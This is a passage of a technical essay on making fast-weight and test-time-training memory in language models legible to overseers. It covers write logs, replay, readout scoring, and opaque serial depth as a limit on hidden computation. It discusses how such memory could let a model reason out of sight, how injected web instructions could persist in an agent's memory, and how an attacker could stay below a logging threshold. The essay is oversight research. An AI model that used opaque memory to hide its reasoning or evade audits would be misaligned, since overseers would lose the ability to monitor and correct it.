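# Designs for making test-time learned memory readable by a model or its overseers

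## How a model writes to its own weights while it runs, and what reading them would require

A language model is made up of weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterward. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Most models store what they have processed so far in a growing list with an entry for every token. Some newer models instead store information by changing some of their weights as the text comes in, and those changes carry information from earlier passages to later ones. Researchers call the period after training "test time", so what such a model stores from its input is its test-time memory.

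Memory held in a fixed set of changing weights takes up no more room after a million tokens than after ten, whereas a list with an entry per token grows with the text, and so does the work of searching it. But the weights are harder to read. Each entry in the list belongs to a token of text that anyone can look up, while thousands of tokens may have contributed to a single changed weight.

Developers might find out what those numbers hold in several ways. They can log every change, link parts of the memory to source passages, measure the weights from outside, train a second model to describe them in words, or question the model itself. They can also keep a readable store alongside the weights, or have the model write text before it changes its weights. Judging any of these methods requires some arithmetic to work out what a write does to the weights, and a standard for what counts as having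 read that write.

### Fast weights, keys, values and queries

Fast weights are weights that change while the model processes an input, whereas the ordinary trained weights, which stay fixed, are called slow weights. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces the idea to proposals by Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981 and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987. Neither proposal gave a network a way to learn what changes to make. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a way to do this in 1991, using a slow network that learns to produce the weight changes of a fast one by gradient descent, the usual training method.

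Three matrices among the slow weights turn each token's vector into three more vectors. The key k is the address to write to, the value v is the content to store, and the query q is the address to read from. A transformer, the standard design for language models, appends every key and value to its list. It reads from the list with an operation called attention, which compares the current query with every key, converts the match scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and returns the average of the values, weighted by those proportions.

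Leave out the softmax and the list becomes unnecessary. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out the algebra: the sums rearrange so that a single matrix S of fixed size gives exactly the same outputs. Writing and reading become

S_t = S_(t-1) + v k^T

y = S_t q

The product v k^T is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. If k has length 1, multiplying this table by k gives back v. Updating the fast weights with such a product is called a write. The fast-weight matrix replaces the list of keys and values, but no one can take the stored pairs out of it one at a time.

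### The delta rule and its gated form

Adding to a matrix of fixed size goes wrong sooner or later. Two keys leave each other alone only if they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys. Beyond that number, as Schlag and colleagues point out, a read returns a mixture of several values. Their remedy borrows an error-correcting rule from 1960, the delta rule:

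S_t = S_(t-1) + b(v - S_(t-1)k)k^T

The term S_(t-1)k is what the memory already returns for the key k. The rule subtracts it from the new value v, scales the difference by b, and writes only the result to the memory. The model computes b, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. If b = 0, the memory doesn't change, and if b = 1 and the key has length 1, the memory then returns exactly v for that key.

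One weakness remains: each write corrects one key, so the memory has no quick way to clear itself when the subject changes. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a gate, a second learned number a between 0 and 1 that shrinks everything already in the matrix:

S_t = a S_(t-1)(I - b k k^T) + b v k^T

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. At a = 1 this is the delta rule again, multiplied out, and as a approaches 0, the memory empties.

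"Gated Delta Networks" tests how much stored information models of 1.3 billion parameters can retrieve. The plain delta rule retrieved a passkey from 8,000 tokens of filler 98.8% of the time and the gated version 91.8%, against 30.4% for Mamba2, which has a shrinking gate but no delta rule. A long random identifier was much harder. The gated version recovered it 86.6% of the time from 1,000 tokens but only 27.6% from 4,000, which is not a long text, though the models are small by current standards.

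### Two writes, worked by hand

A memory small enough to work through by hand shows where the losses come from. Let S be a single row of two numbers, so that each value is one number and each key is a pair of numbers. Let b = 1, and let S start at (0, 0).

Write the value 5 at key (1, 0). The memory returns 0 for this key, the difference is 5, and S becomes (5, 0).

The next write stores the value 1 at key (0.6, 0.8). No write has used this key before, but it overlaps with the earlier key, so the memory already returns 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 for it. The difference is 1 - 3 = -2, and adding -2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the row gives S = (3.8, -1.6).

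Reading the second key gives 3.8 × 0.6 - 1.6 × 0.8 = 1, as it should. Reading the first key gives 3.8. Nothing in the model "forgot" the 5, and there was no gate to shrink it. Correcting the second key by 2 cost the first key 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, simply because the keys point in partly the same direction. Other rules and other orders do the damage elsewhere:

| Rule | Final state | Read at (1, 0) | Read at (0.6, 0.8) |
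|---|---|---|---|
| Addition only | (5.6, 0.8) | 5.6 | 4 |
| Delta rule | (3.8, -1.6) | 3.8 | 1 |
| Delta rule, writes in reverse order | (5, 0.8) | 5 | 3.64 |
| Delta rule, gate a = 0.5 at the second write | (2.2, -0.4) | 2.2 | 1 |

The final state also doesn't determine which writes produced it. A single write of about 4.12 at key (0.92, -0.39) would also produce (3.8, -1.6), so no calculation on those two numbers can distinguish the two histories. The memory has no empty addresses either. The query (0, 1) returns -1.6, which looks like any other stored value, even though the model never wrote to that key.

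If the text presents the value 1 at key (0.6, 0.8) again, the difference is zero and the write changes nothing. The size of a write therefore reflects how far a token's value is from what the memory already returns for its key, so an important token can leave the memory unchanged if an earlier token stored the same value at the same key.

### When the memory is itself a small network

Yang and colleagues note that the delta rule is a step of gradient descent, with step size b, to reduce the squared error between S k and v. Because the rule trains S, S can be any small network, not only a matrix, as long as each new token can train it a little.

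That is the design of Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, whose test-time training (TTT) layers contain a model f with weights W:

W_t = W_(t-1) - η∇ℓ(W_(t-1); x_t), where ℓ = ‖f(k; W) - v‖²

The loss ℓ measures how badly f reproduces the value from the key. Its gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the rule moves W in the opposite direction, with step size η. The layer reads from memory by running f on the query. Sun and colleagues tried a linear f and a two-layer network. In their experiments, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, predictions kept improving through 32,000 tokens of context, whereas those of Mamba, a recurrent model with a simpler state, stopped improving after 16,000.

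Such a model is trained in two loops. The inner loop updates W on the current text and still runs when people use the model. The outer loop runs before then and trains the slow weights, including the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, so that the inner loop's updates help predict the next token. The memory is hard to read partly because the outer loop rewards it only for being useful to the model's later layers, not for being legible to a person.

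Training on one token at a time is slow, so Sun and colleagues compute gradients for 16 tokens at once from the same starting weights. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) update the weights once per chunk of 4,096 tokens. This also complicates reading the weights, because a single update can combine the effects of 4,096 tokens.

*Titans*, from Google Research, builds on the same loss. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, call the gradient "surprise", since it is large when the memory's output for a key is far from the value that arrives. In the worked example, the surprise at the second write comes from the gap of 2 between the expected 3 and the actual 1. Their rule for a memory M has two lines:

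Z_t = η_t Z_(t-1) - θ_t ∇ℓ(M_(t-1); x_t)

M_t = (1 - α_t) M_(t-1) + Z_t

Z is a running total of surprise. The number θ sets how much of the current token's surprise is added, and η sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over. Behrouz and colleagues include the carry-over because the tokens after a surprising event may matter even if none of them is surprising on its own. The gate α controls forgetting and works in the opposite direction from the gate a above, so α = 1 erases the old memory. The model reads the memory by running M on a query without updating M, and the result can be combined with ordinary attention in several ways.

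The carry-over makes it harder to tell which token caused which change. If η stays at 0.9 and nothing fades, a token's gradient eventually moves the weights by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its initial update, and nine tenths of that movement happens while the model is processing other tokens. If M has more than one layer, the effects of separate writes don't simply add, because how one write affects a later read depends on all the others. Some trained memories also do not behave as stores of key-value pairs at all.

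### Why the model cannot list its memory

A read takes one query and returns one vector. No operation can list the contents, because they do not exist as separate items. After two writes, for example, the row (3.8, -1.6) contains neither a 5 nor a 1. The model also cannot choose its queries freely, because the slow weights compute each query from the current token. A user who types "list everything you have stored" gets answers only to the queries those words produce. Content stored under a key far from those queries stays unread, but it remains in the weights and can change the answer to any later query that overlaps with that key.

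Someone with direct access to the weights can at least recover all of a linear memory, since d queries are enough to reconstruct the matrix when the keys have d dimensions. In the worked example, the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 3.8 and -1.6, which are the matrix's only entries. But the overseer has no guide to what the returned vectors mean to the later layers of the network, which turn them into words and actions. The size of the memory is also a problem. The small four-layer experimental models in *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal, 2026) had memories of up to about 3.1 million numbers.

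### What counts as having read a memory

A reader might want to know what the memory holds, which text put it there, or how it affects the model's behaviour, and answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. For example, the memory returns 3.8 for the key (1, 0). That value came from a write of 5 and a later write that subtracted 1.2. Its effect on behaviour depends on the downstream layers, which may or may not treat 3.8 differently from 5.

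Different readers need different information from the memory. A model answering a question about an earlier passage needs the stored content. An overseer, such as a developer, an outside auditor or an automated monitor, may care more about what caused a change to the memory, for instance after suspecting that a web page slipped instructions into the memory of an agent that visited it. An overseer deciding whether to let the agent carry on needs to know how the memory affects the agent's behaviour.

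A readout should meet two standards, whoever reads it. It is faithful if its statements match what the memory does to the model's behaviour, and complete if it leaves out nothing in the memory that affects behaviour. If the text gives 5 as the value for key (1, 0) but the memory returns 3.8, the statement "The memory holds 5 at key (1, 0)" is unfaithful, even though it matches the text. "Key (1, 0) returns 3.8" is faithful but incomplete. A printout of every number in the matrix is faithful and complete but useless, so completeness is only worth pursuing alongside a limit on length and a requirement that people can understand the readout.

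Completeness concerns what is in the memory, which can be far less than what was in the text. Pari and colleagues observe that once the state has discarded something, nobody can recover it from the state alone. Their experiment also shows that a memory can hold enough of something to recognise it but too little to reproduce it. A model processed examples of several mathematical functions and later had to apply one of them to a new input. Applying a function accurately took roughly 3,000 numbers of memory when there was only one, and about 3 million when there were three to choose from. Recognising which of the three was in play took only about 3,000. A readout stating only that "function A is stored" would therefore mislead anyone who needed to know whether the model could apply the function or only recognise it.

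### How to score a readout

The natural starting point is to plant known content in the memory and test whether a reader can recover it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a general test of this kind for whether people can interpret some internal part of a model. The experimenter sets up a situation with a hidden variable and checks how well one can predict the variable from that part alone. For a fast-weight memory, the experimenter draws a fact at random from a list, inserts it into a long text, lets the model process the text, and gives the reader only the resulting weights. Drawing the fact at random fixes how often a guess would succeed. Failure is harder to interpret than success because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn, the part under examination may never have contained the information.

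A correct answer shows that the fact can be recovered from the weights, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the experimenter erases the memory by resetting the fast weights to their starting values, then asks the model the same question. If the model still answers correctly, the answer came from somewhere else, probably ordinary attention, which in many of these models covers a window of recent tokens (4,096 in the language models of Cai and colleagues). The planted fact therefore has to lie further back than that window.

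Erasing one item and leaving the rest would be more informative, but the items are mixed in the same weights, so deleting one can change what the others return. For example, subtracting the first write, (5, 0), from the final state, (3.8, -1.6), leaves (-1.2, -1.6). The second key should be unaffected, but it now returns -2 instead of 1. If behaviour changed after such a deletion, an experimenter could not be sure which item was responsible.

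For completeness one can compare behaviour across three versions of the model on the same prompts: with its memory intact, with its memory erased, and with its memory erased but the readout supplied as text. Write D for the distance between two versions' output probabilities. Then

completeness score = 1 - D(intact, readout) / D(intact, erased)

A score of 1 means that the text fully replaces the memory, and 0 means that it helps no more than having no text. The score holds only for the prompts in the test. If some content matters only when a rare phrase appears, and no test prompt contains that phrase, omitting the content from the readout doesn't lower the score. This is a serious gap when the concern is concealment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend searching for questions that the reader cannot answer. The score can also be too low, because text in a prompt affects the model through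 a different route than weights do, so even a perfect description might not have quite the same effect.

### How much a model can compute out of sight

The case for making this memory readable rests largely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which overseers read to catch bad plans. The chain of thought is informative partly because, within a single pass, information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the early layers only through a written token. Long reasoning therefore has to appear as text.

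Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through anything people can interpret. They define it precisely by describing the network as a circuit of simple operations, taking the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and counting the steps on its longest path between interpretable points. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate a depth of at most 11,662 steps, a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

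Memory can let a model carry results forward without writing them as tokens. Suppose a model reads from an uninterpretable memory, computes, and writes the result back for a later query to use. If that memory persists between queries, Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude, no combination of layers, tokens and vector width limits the depth of hidden computation. Each stored item may depend on any amount of earlier hidden computation. Counting calls to the model or writes to the memory would still give a limit, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring.

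How far this applies to fast weights depends on the update rule. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues find that delta-rule layers increase depth only moderately. The delta rule is linear in S, so a computer can combine writes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process a long sequence in few successive steps. This shortcut lowers the measured depth because the measure is based on the shallowest equivalent circuit. They list test-time training among the changes that increase depth substantially, because each update can carry hidden state forward in the weights. They add that reasonable definitions could treat many such schemes more leniently, but not those in which the outer loop trains the model to make good use of its own updates.

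In most designs each layer has its own fast weights, but in the shared memory of Cai and colleagues all layers use one set. An early layer can therefore read what a late layer wrote in the previous chunk, a backward route that a transformer lacks. Performance fell when the researchers blocked reads across layers, so the trained models do use these connections. But a text of 32,000 tokens contains only about eight chunks of 4,096, so a hidden chain of reasoning can pass through the network about eight times, which is more than once but far less than once per token.

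The depth bound depends heavily on whether people can read the hidden state. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a block of text and refines it over repeated steps, passes an internal state from each step to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated that the model's depth bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if this state counts as uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if it counts as interpretable.

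A good readout of fast weights could in principle be very useful, but only under one view of what "interpretable" means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept evidence that people can use the state to answer questions about the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the state must come from a process that started out imitating human text and other media people understand, and training must not have repurposed its tokens to encode something else. Text that a model learns to write to reconstruct hidden numbers fails this test, since it may drift into an arbitrary code. By this standard, a readout added afterwards does not reduce the depth, however accurate it is, and keeping the memory in text from the start is safer. Developers can apply the stricter standard before training a model, which is an advantage. But it seems to undervalue a readout that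 has passed the tests of the previous section, because no rule about architecture can supply that kind of evidence.

### Memory that resets and memory that persists

A fast-weight memory may last for one input or for many. Cai and colleagues reset the fast weights to their learned starting values between sequences, and Schlag and colleagues start their delta-rule memory at zero for each sequence. Anything hidden in such a memory is erased when the input ends, but an agent working on a long task may stay within a single input for a long time.

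Persistent memory carries over from one session to the next. Text from Monday can then affect an action on Friday in a conversation that never mentions it, and the overseer of Friday's session has no transcript in which to look for the cause. It is also the case in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on depth. Nothing in the update rules above stands in the way, since an operator need only save the matrix and load it again. (The "persistent memory" in *Titans* is something else, a set of trained parameters that stay fixed during use.)

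The models of 2026 mostly stay on the safer side of this line, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 has delta-rule layers, whose memory is specific to the current sequence. Sheffield and colleagues describe any memories that today's models carry between sessions as text, and they treat stored activations or other opaque memories as something developers might adopt later. They also note that the depth of closed models is unknown because their developers do not publish the architectures.

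## Write logs: recording each update to the memory

A write log records each update to the memory and links it to the token or chunk that caused it. The operator keeps the log outside the memory and can use it to find which writes produced the row (3.8, -1.6), which nobody can work out from the row alone. Logging doesn't change how the model runs, so it doesn't affect the task score. It does take storage and time, and long texts need so much storage that most of the practical choices are about how to log less.

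### What goes into an entry

A delta-rule write adds one product of two vectors to the matrix. Regrouping the terms of the gated rule makes this visible:

u_t = b_t(v_t - a_t S_(t-1) k_t)

S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + u_t k_t^T

Here u is the correction, the part of the new value that the memory did not already return. An entry needs the key k, the correction u and the two gates a and b, along with labels for the token, layer and head. If the memory started empty, anyone with the entries can rebuild the state by adding up the products, each shrunk by the gates that came after it:

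S_T = Σ_t (a_(t+1) a_(t+2) … a_T) u_t k_t^T

The log for the two-write example records a correction of 5 at key (1, 0) and a correction of -2 at key (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 × (1, 0) and -2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives the final state, (3.8, -1.6). With a gate of 0.5 at the second write, the memory returns 1.5 for the second key instead of 3, so the second correction is -0.5. The gate also halves the first entry's contribution, so the sum is 0.5 × 5 × (1, 0) - 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, -0.4), which matches the final state with the gate.

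The same format works for a family of models. *DeltaLog* (Lin, Sun and Sun, 2026) describes six designs, including plain linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, as updates that shrink the old state and add a product of two vectors. Some of these designs use a separate gate for every coordinate of the key, which makes each log entry about 50% larger.

### Dividing an output among earlier writes

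Reading the memory means multiplying it by a query q, and the sum above can be multiplied term by term:

y = Σ_t (a_(t+1) … a_T) u_t (k_t · q)

The dot product k_t · q is a single number that measures how well a write's key matches the query, so each write contributes its own correction, scaled by that match and by the later gates. In the example, reading key (1, 0) gives 5 from the first write and -1.2 from the second. The query (0, 1), an address the model never wrote to, returns -1.6, all from the second write.

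*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applies this to ordinary training. Each step of gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights by adding the product of an error signal and an input. The trained layer's output therefore equals the output of its starting weights plus attention, without the softmax, over every example it was trained on. The paper calls this the dual form and traces the mathematics to 1964 work on the perceptron. A fast-weight matrix is the same kind of layer, but it is trained while the model runs.

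To test whether the dual form explains anything, they recorded the inputs to each layer while training small networks. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 384,000 recorded presentations. For each new image, they added up the attention on the recorded examples of each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the most attention matched the network's answer on 84.7% of the images it classified correctly and 60.1% of those it got wrong. Both figures are far above chance but leave much unexplained. One likely reason is that the totals measure only how well the keys match and ignore the error signals, so an example that pushes against the answer counts as support for it. Someone with a full log could do better by scoring each write on how far its contribution points in the direction of the total output, so that writes pushing the other way count as negative.

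Irie and colleagues also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. They write that "nothing is forgotten" in the dual form, because every digit is still in the sum, but the clothing entries now interfere. In one example, the network mistook a handwritten 1 for a 3, apparently because it attended to dresses, which are class 3 in the clothing set. A write log would let an overseer find such interference in a fast-weight memory and identify the later text that caused it. Entries do fade in a memory with gates. At a constant gate of 0.99, an entry keeps about 0.004% of its weight after 1,000 tokens, so the operator can delete it from the log with almost no effect on the rebuilt state.

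### Memories with more than one layer

A log can also be used to rebuild a memory that is a small network. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma et al., 2026) shows that each layer's weights change by a product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Recording both vectors for every layer is enough to recover all the weights, so an entry for a two-layer memory is about twice as long as one for a single-layer memory.

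Dividing up an output is harder. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, prove that a dual form survives if the last layer is linear and has no bias term:

y = (W_0 + Σ_i g_i φ_i(k_i)^T) φ_T(q)

Here W_0 is the last layer's starting weights, g_i is the correction from write i, and φ is what the hidden layers compute. The sum has the same form as before, but φ_T depends on every write that changed the hidden layers, and the sum has no separate term for those changes.

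For example, suppose a memory computes w₂ × w₁ × q, with both weights starting at 1. If one write raises w₁ to 2 and a later write raises w₂ to 4, the query 1 returns 8. The formula assigns 2 of this to the starting weights, 6 to the later write and nothing to the earlier one, even though the output would be only 4 without the earlier write.

A developer could avoid this by fixing the hidden layers and letting the model write only to the last one. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a language model with a multi-layer memory, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.43 to 15.93, and the memory layer ran more than twice as fast. That model writes in large chunks and rescales its weights after each write, so a log would have to record the rescaling and could divide an output only among chunks. Loo and colleagues find that a network memory predicts text better than Gated DeltaNet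 at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. But Gated DeltaNet's memory is a plain matrix, so their result doesn't count against a network whose hidden layers stay fixed.

The carry-over of surprise in *Titans* is less of a problem for someone reading a log than for someone watching the weights. Liu and colleagues show that it amounts to multiplying each token's correction by the sum of the carry-over factors since that token, so an operator who logs the gradients and the factors can attribute a delayed weight change to the token that caused it.

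### What the log costs to store

With keys and values of 128 dimensions, a memory matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. Each log entry has 128 numbers for the key, 128 for the correction and two for the gates, or 258 in all. After 64 tokens the log is larger than the memory. It grows at nearly the same rate as an ordinary attention cache, which stores 256 numbers per token for a head of this size.

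So the log keeps growing, which fixed-size memory was supposed to avoid. But the operator can move the log to a disk because the model never reads it, whereas a transformer has to keep its cache in fast GPU memory and search it for every new token.

The log would need a big disk. In a model with 30 memory layers, each with 32 heads of this size, one token would produce about 745 kilobytes of log at the precision Lin and colleagues use, which is 16 bits for keys and 32 bits for corrections and gates. The token itself, saved as a vocabulary number, takes 4 bytes, and the model's complete state takes 63 megabytes.

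| What the operator keeps | Storage for a million tokens | How to recover an earlier memory |
|---|---|---|
| An entry for every token | 745 GB | Add up the entries |
| Entries for the strongest 5% of writes | 37 GB | Approximately, by adding up the entries |
| The weights after every 4,096 tokens | 15 GB | Load them, at chunk ends only |
| The text, and the weights every 100,000 tokens | 0.6 GB | Load the weights and rerun up to 100,000 tokens |
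| The text alone | 0.004 GB | Rerun from the start |

Logging only strong or surprising writes is risky. If two web pages give the same instruction, the first may produce a large write and the second almost none, so the log would include only the first page. Many small, unlogged writes can also add up to a large change, and an attacker who knew the threshold could try to stay below it.

The operator can at least measure the effect of missing entries by subtracting the logged writes from the actual state. If the log in the two-write example held only the first write, the value calculated from it at the second key would be 3, but the memory returns 1. The difference of -2 must come from writes that the operator did not log. An auditor can't identify those writes from the difference, but can tell that the log doesn't account for this read.

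Logging one record per chunk takes less storage than logging each token, provided the chunks are long. The change in the matrix over a chunk takes 16,384 numbers however many tokens the chunk contains. That is four numbers per token for a chunk of 4,096 tokens, but 1,024 per token for a chunk of 16, about four times as many as separate entries would need. Below about 64 tokens, logging each token takes less storage. The drawback of a long chunk is that its record can be traced only to several pages of text as a whole. If those pages matter, the operator can rerun the chunk and compute the individual entries.

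Operators can also compress saved weights. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shrank the delta-rule state of Qwen3.8-27B about fivefold while the model ran. Average accuracy over seven reasoning benchmarks was 80.59%, against 80.60% at full precision. Cruder rounding to 8 bits lowered it to 71.86%, because the errors carry over from each write to the next. A compressed checkpoint would therefore be good enough for many investigations, but not where the operator needs an exact match.

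### Saving the text and replaying it

The options in the last two rows of the table need far fewer resources than the first, so detailed logging needs a justification. If the memory resets after each input, it always starts from the same weights, and the text, model version and settings determine every write. Anyone who has these can recompute the log entries for the rare conversation that calls for an investigation, so there is no need to store them.

 

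This objection is right in principle, and Irie and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about ordinary training. They estimate that recording the inputs to a single attention layer of GPT-3 throughout its training would take 14 petabytes. They propose instead to train once, compute the queries of interest, then train again and keep only the strongest matches. For fast weights, the second run only requires reading the text again.

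But the replay has to repeat the original computation closely. Different chunk boundaries, for example, produce different writes. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) found that a *Titans* model trained with chunks of 64 tokens predicted text best when it also used 64-token chunks at run time. In Loo and colleagues' design, the model approximates the writes for a prompt but computes them exactly for text it generates, so feeding an old conversation back in as one long prompt would give a slightly different memory.

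Bit-for-bit replay is possible under strict conditions. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) tested it on ordinary language-model training. His system saves checkpoints and logs 32 bytes for each small batch, including the random seed and the learning rate, with a separate list of the examples used. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and list took 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint, and the replay reproduced every parameter exactly. These runs used a single GPU with fixed software. A commercial service spreads a model over many GPUs and mixes requests from different users, which can change the rounding, so replay there may be only approximate.

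The objection is much weaker when memory persists across sessions. To explain Friday's memory by replay, the operator must keep everything the model has read since the memory began, as well as each version of the slow weights used in that time, and the model may have used several versions. Saving a checkpoint at the end of each session limits how much has to be replayed, and each checkpoint takes 63 megabytes in the example above.

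Deletion is a harder problem because if an operator deletes a user's text for privacy but leaves the memory alone, the text's influence remains and the evidence of where it came from is gone. Detailed log entries would preserve that evidence, but they are computed from the deleted text, so it is safer to treat them as a copy of it. X notes that even bare identifiers can be a problem if they reveal who a person is.

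### Undoing a write

Deleting an entry from the log and subtracting its product from the memory does not undo the write. In the two-write example, the subtraction left -2 at the second key instead of 1, because the second correction was computed with the first write in memory. From an empty memory, the correction would have been 1 and the final state would have been (0.6, 0.8).

Yao and colleagues give the formula for how a change E in the state passes through a later write, which in the notation used here is

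E_t = a_t E_(t-1)(I - b_t k_t k_t^T)

They use it to follow rounding errors, but it also works for an unwanted write. The first write put (5, 0) into the memory. Passing this through the second write gives (5, 0) - 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4). Subtracting that from (3.8, -1.6) leaves (0.6, 0.8), as it should. This small replay needs only the later keys and gates from the log.

Undoing a write from the log is exact only if the later keys, values and gates would have been the same without it. In a model with many layers they mostly wouldn't be, because above the bottom layer a token's key and value depend on what the lower layers read from their own memories. Removing one passage therefore changes the later writes in those layers. To undo the passage exactly, one has to load a checkpoint from before it and rerun the whole model on the remaining text.

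Even "the remaining text" must be defined. X found that blanking deleted examples in place and closing the gaps they left produced different weights from the same remaining data. In a conversation, the model's later replies may also repeat information from the deleted passage. Replay can be slow too. If one deleted item lies at a random point in the history, the operator must rerun half of the history on average, and for 20 scattered items the average rises to 95%.

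The most recent write is an exception, because no other write has yet built on it. This matters for speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a faster drafter propose several tokens that the main model then accepts or rejects. A transformer can cut rejected tokens off the end of its cache, but *TreeWY* (2026) points out that a Gated DeltaNet state can't be truncated this way. *SpecLA* (2026) compares saving the full state, which takes too much memory, with replaying the accepted tokens, which repeats too much computation. As a compromise, it keeps a write log that lasts only a few tokens, storing the vectors behind each update and applying only the accepted ones.

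### Two systems that keep or replay writes

Lin and colleagues' *DeltaLog* keeps a similar log purely for speed. Normally a GPU rewrites all 16,384 numbers of a matrix for each token, although the token supplies only about 256 new ones. *DeltaLog* leaves the matrix unchanged for a few tokens, appends each key, correction and gate to a log, and combines the log with the matrix whenever the model reads the memory. It merges the entries into the matrix and clears the log every eight tokens for Gated DeltaNet and every four for Kimi Delta Attention.

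Two complete models ran 1.05 to 1.20 times as fast this way. Longer logs eventually slowed the memory down, because each read has to go through more entries. Rounding also made the outputs of the memory operations differ from those of the usual calculation by at most 0.45%.

An operator could turn this into an audit log by copying the entries out before each merge. If the 30-layer model above served 256 requests at once, at the 13.4 milliseconds per token that Lin and colleagues measured on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the copies would total roughly 14 gigabytes per second, or 50 terabytes an hour. It looks more realistic to copy entries only for requests that a monitor has flagged.

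*M²AdaptVLA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays a write instead. Its robot-control model updates a two-layer memory from camera images at each decision, and it is trained on each demonstration in segments of up to 12 decisions. Errors in one segment normally can't improve how the model wrote to memory in the previous segment, and the model first uses a segment's last write in the next segment, so that write would get no feedback. Training therefore saves the images and the memory from just before the last write, and performs the write again when the next segment begins.

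This is checkpoint and replay on the smallest possible scale. Saving the earlier state also takes fewer numbers than logging the write. One write combines 210 image tokens, and logging them separately would take about 1.7 million numbers, while the whole memory has 1.05 million. Tan and colleagues check a replay by comparing the replayed memory with the original, and the two should match up to numerical precision. The replay happens only in training, and the deployed robot's memory resets at the start of each run.

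The same robot is a practical example of how a deleted record may still have influence. Besides its fast weights, it keeps the five latest entries of a visual record, each combining image features with a reading from the weights. In one run, it had to reopen a drawer that had been open at the start. The last entry that clearly showed the drawer open was dropped at step 320, but the robot still reopened the right drawer around step 864. Tan and colleagues note that dropping an entry does not reset the weights that earlier images changed. But a single run can't prove that the weights carried the information, because a version without fast weights also succeeded in 70% of 20 trials, compared with 90% for the full design.

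### From the cause of a write to its meaning and effect

A log links each change in the weights to a token, but the stored information may have come from earlier text, which attention and the lower memories mix into the token's vector before it reaches an upper layer. For example, the full stop after a malicious paragraph could carry the gist of the paragraph into memory, and the log would point to the full stop. An overseer would have to read the surrounding passage anyway, so logging each chunk rather than each token may lose less than it seems to.

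A reader also can't tell from the entry what the model stored. Its key and correction are lists of numbers, and the memory may not even hold the value v at the key k. Liu and colleagues retrained models so that each write pushed the memory away from its target value instead of toward it. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Replacing the queries with keys made equally little difference. The later layers had evidently learned to use whatever the writes produced. Both designs they tested train the memory with a dot product rather than the squared error behind the delta rule, so the result may not apply to delta-rule memories. It is still a good reason not to label a log entry "the model stored this value".

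The shares in the dual form also don't measure an effect on behaviour. They divide the output of one head in one layer, and many later layers process that output before the model answers. To measure the effect of a suspicious web page, an overseer can rerun the model with the page blanked out and compare what it does. Each page needs its own rerun, so a log helps by reducing the number of pages to test. But if two pages carry the same instruction, the model will still write it into memory in full when only one is blanked, and both pages will look harmless until the overseer blanks them together.

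## Memory slots that can be traced to their source text

In a dense memory, such as a delta-rule matrix, a single write can change every number, so tracing a read means working out how much each earlier token contributed to it. A sparse memory is a large table of numbered rows, called slots, and each write changes only a few of them. An operator can therefore label each slot with an identifier for the text that last changed it, and find that text with one lookup when the model reads the slot.

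In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) at Sakana AI built a memory of this kind and used it to trace one of a model's answers back to the text. Their design, FwPKM, modifies an older kind of memory layer, whose contents stay fixed after training, so that the model can rewrite those contents as it runs.

### How the model finds a slot

Each FwPKM layer has 262,144 slots, and each slot holds a vector of 512 numbers. The layer keeps two tables of 512 keys, and each slot corresponds to a pair of keys, one from each table (512 × 512 = 262,144). This is faster than comparing a query with a separate key for every slot.

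To read, the layer splits the query into two halves and compares each half with the keys in one table. It keeps the eight closest keys from each table, which gives 64 possible pairs, and selects the eight pairs with the best combined scores. It has then found eight slots among 262,144 with only 1,024 key comparisons. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the two halves of the query to a slot's two keys, the slot's weight w is proportional to

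1 / ((0.001 + d₁²)(0.001 + d₂²))

The eight weights add up to 1, and the layer returns the weighted average of the slots' values V:

y = Σ_i w_i V_i

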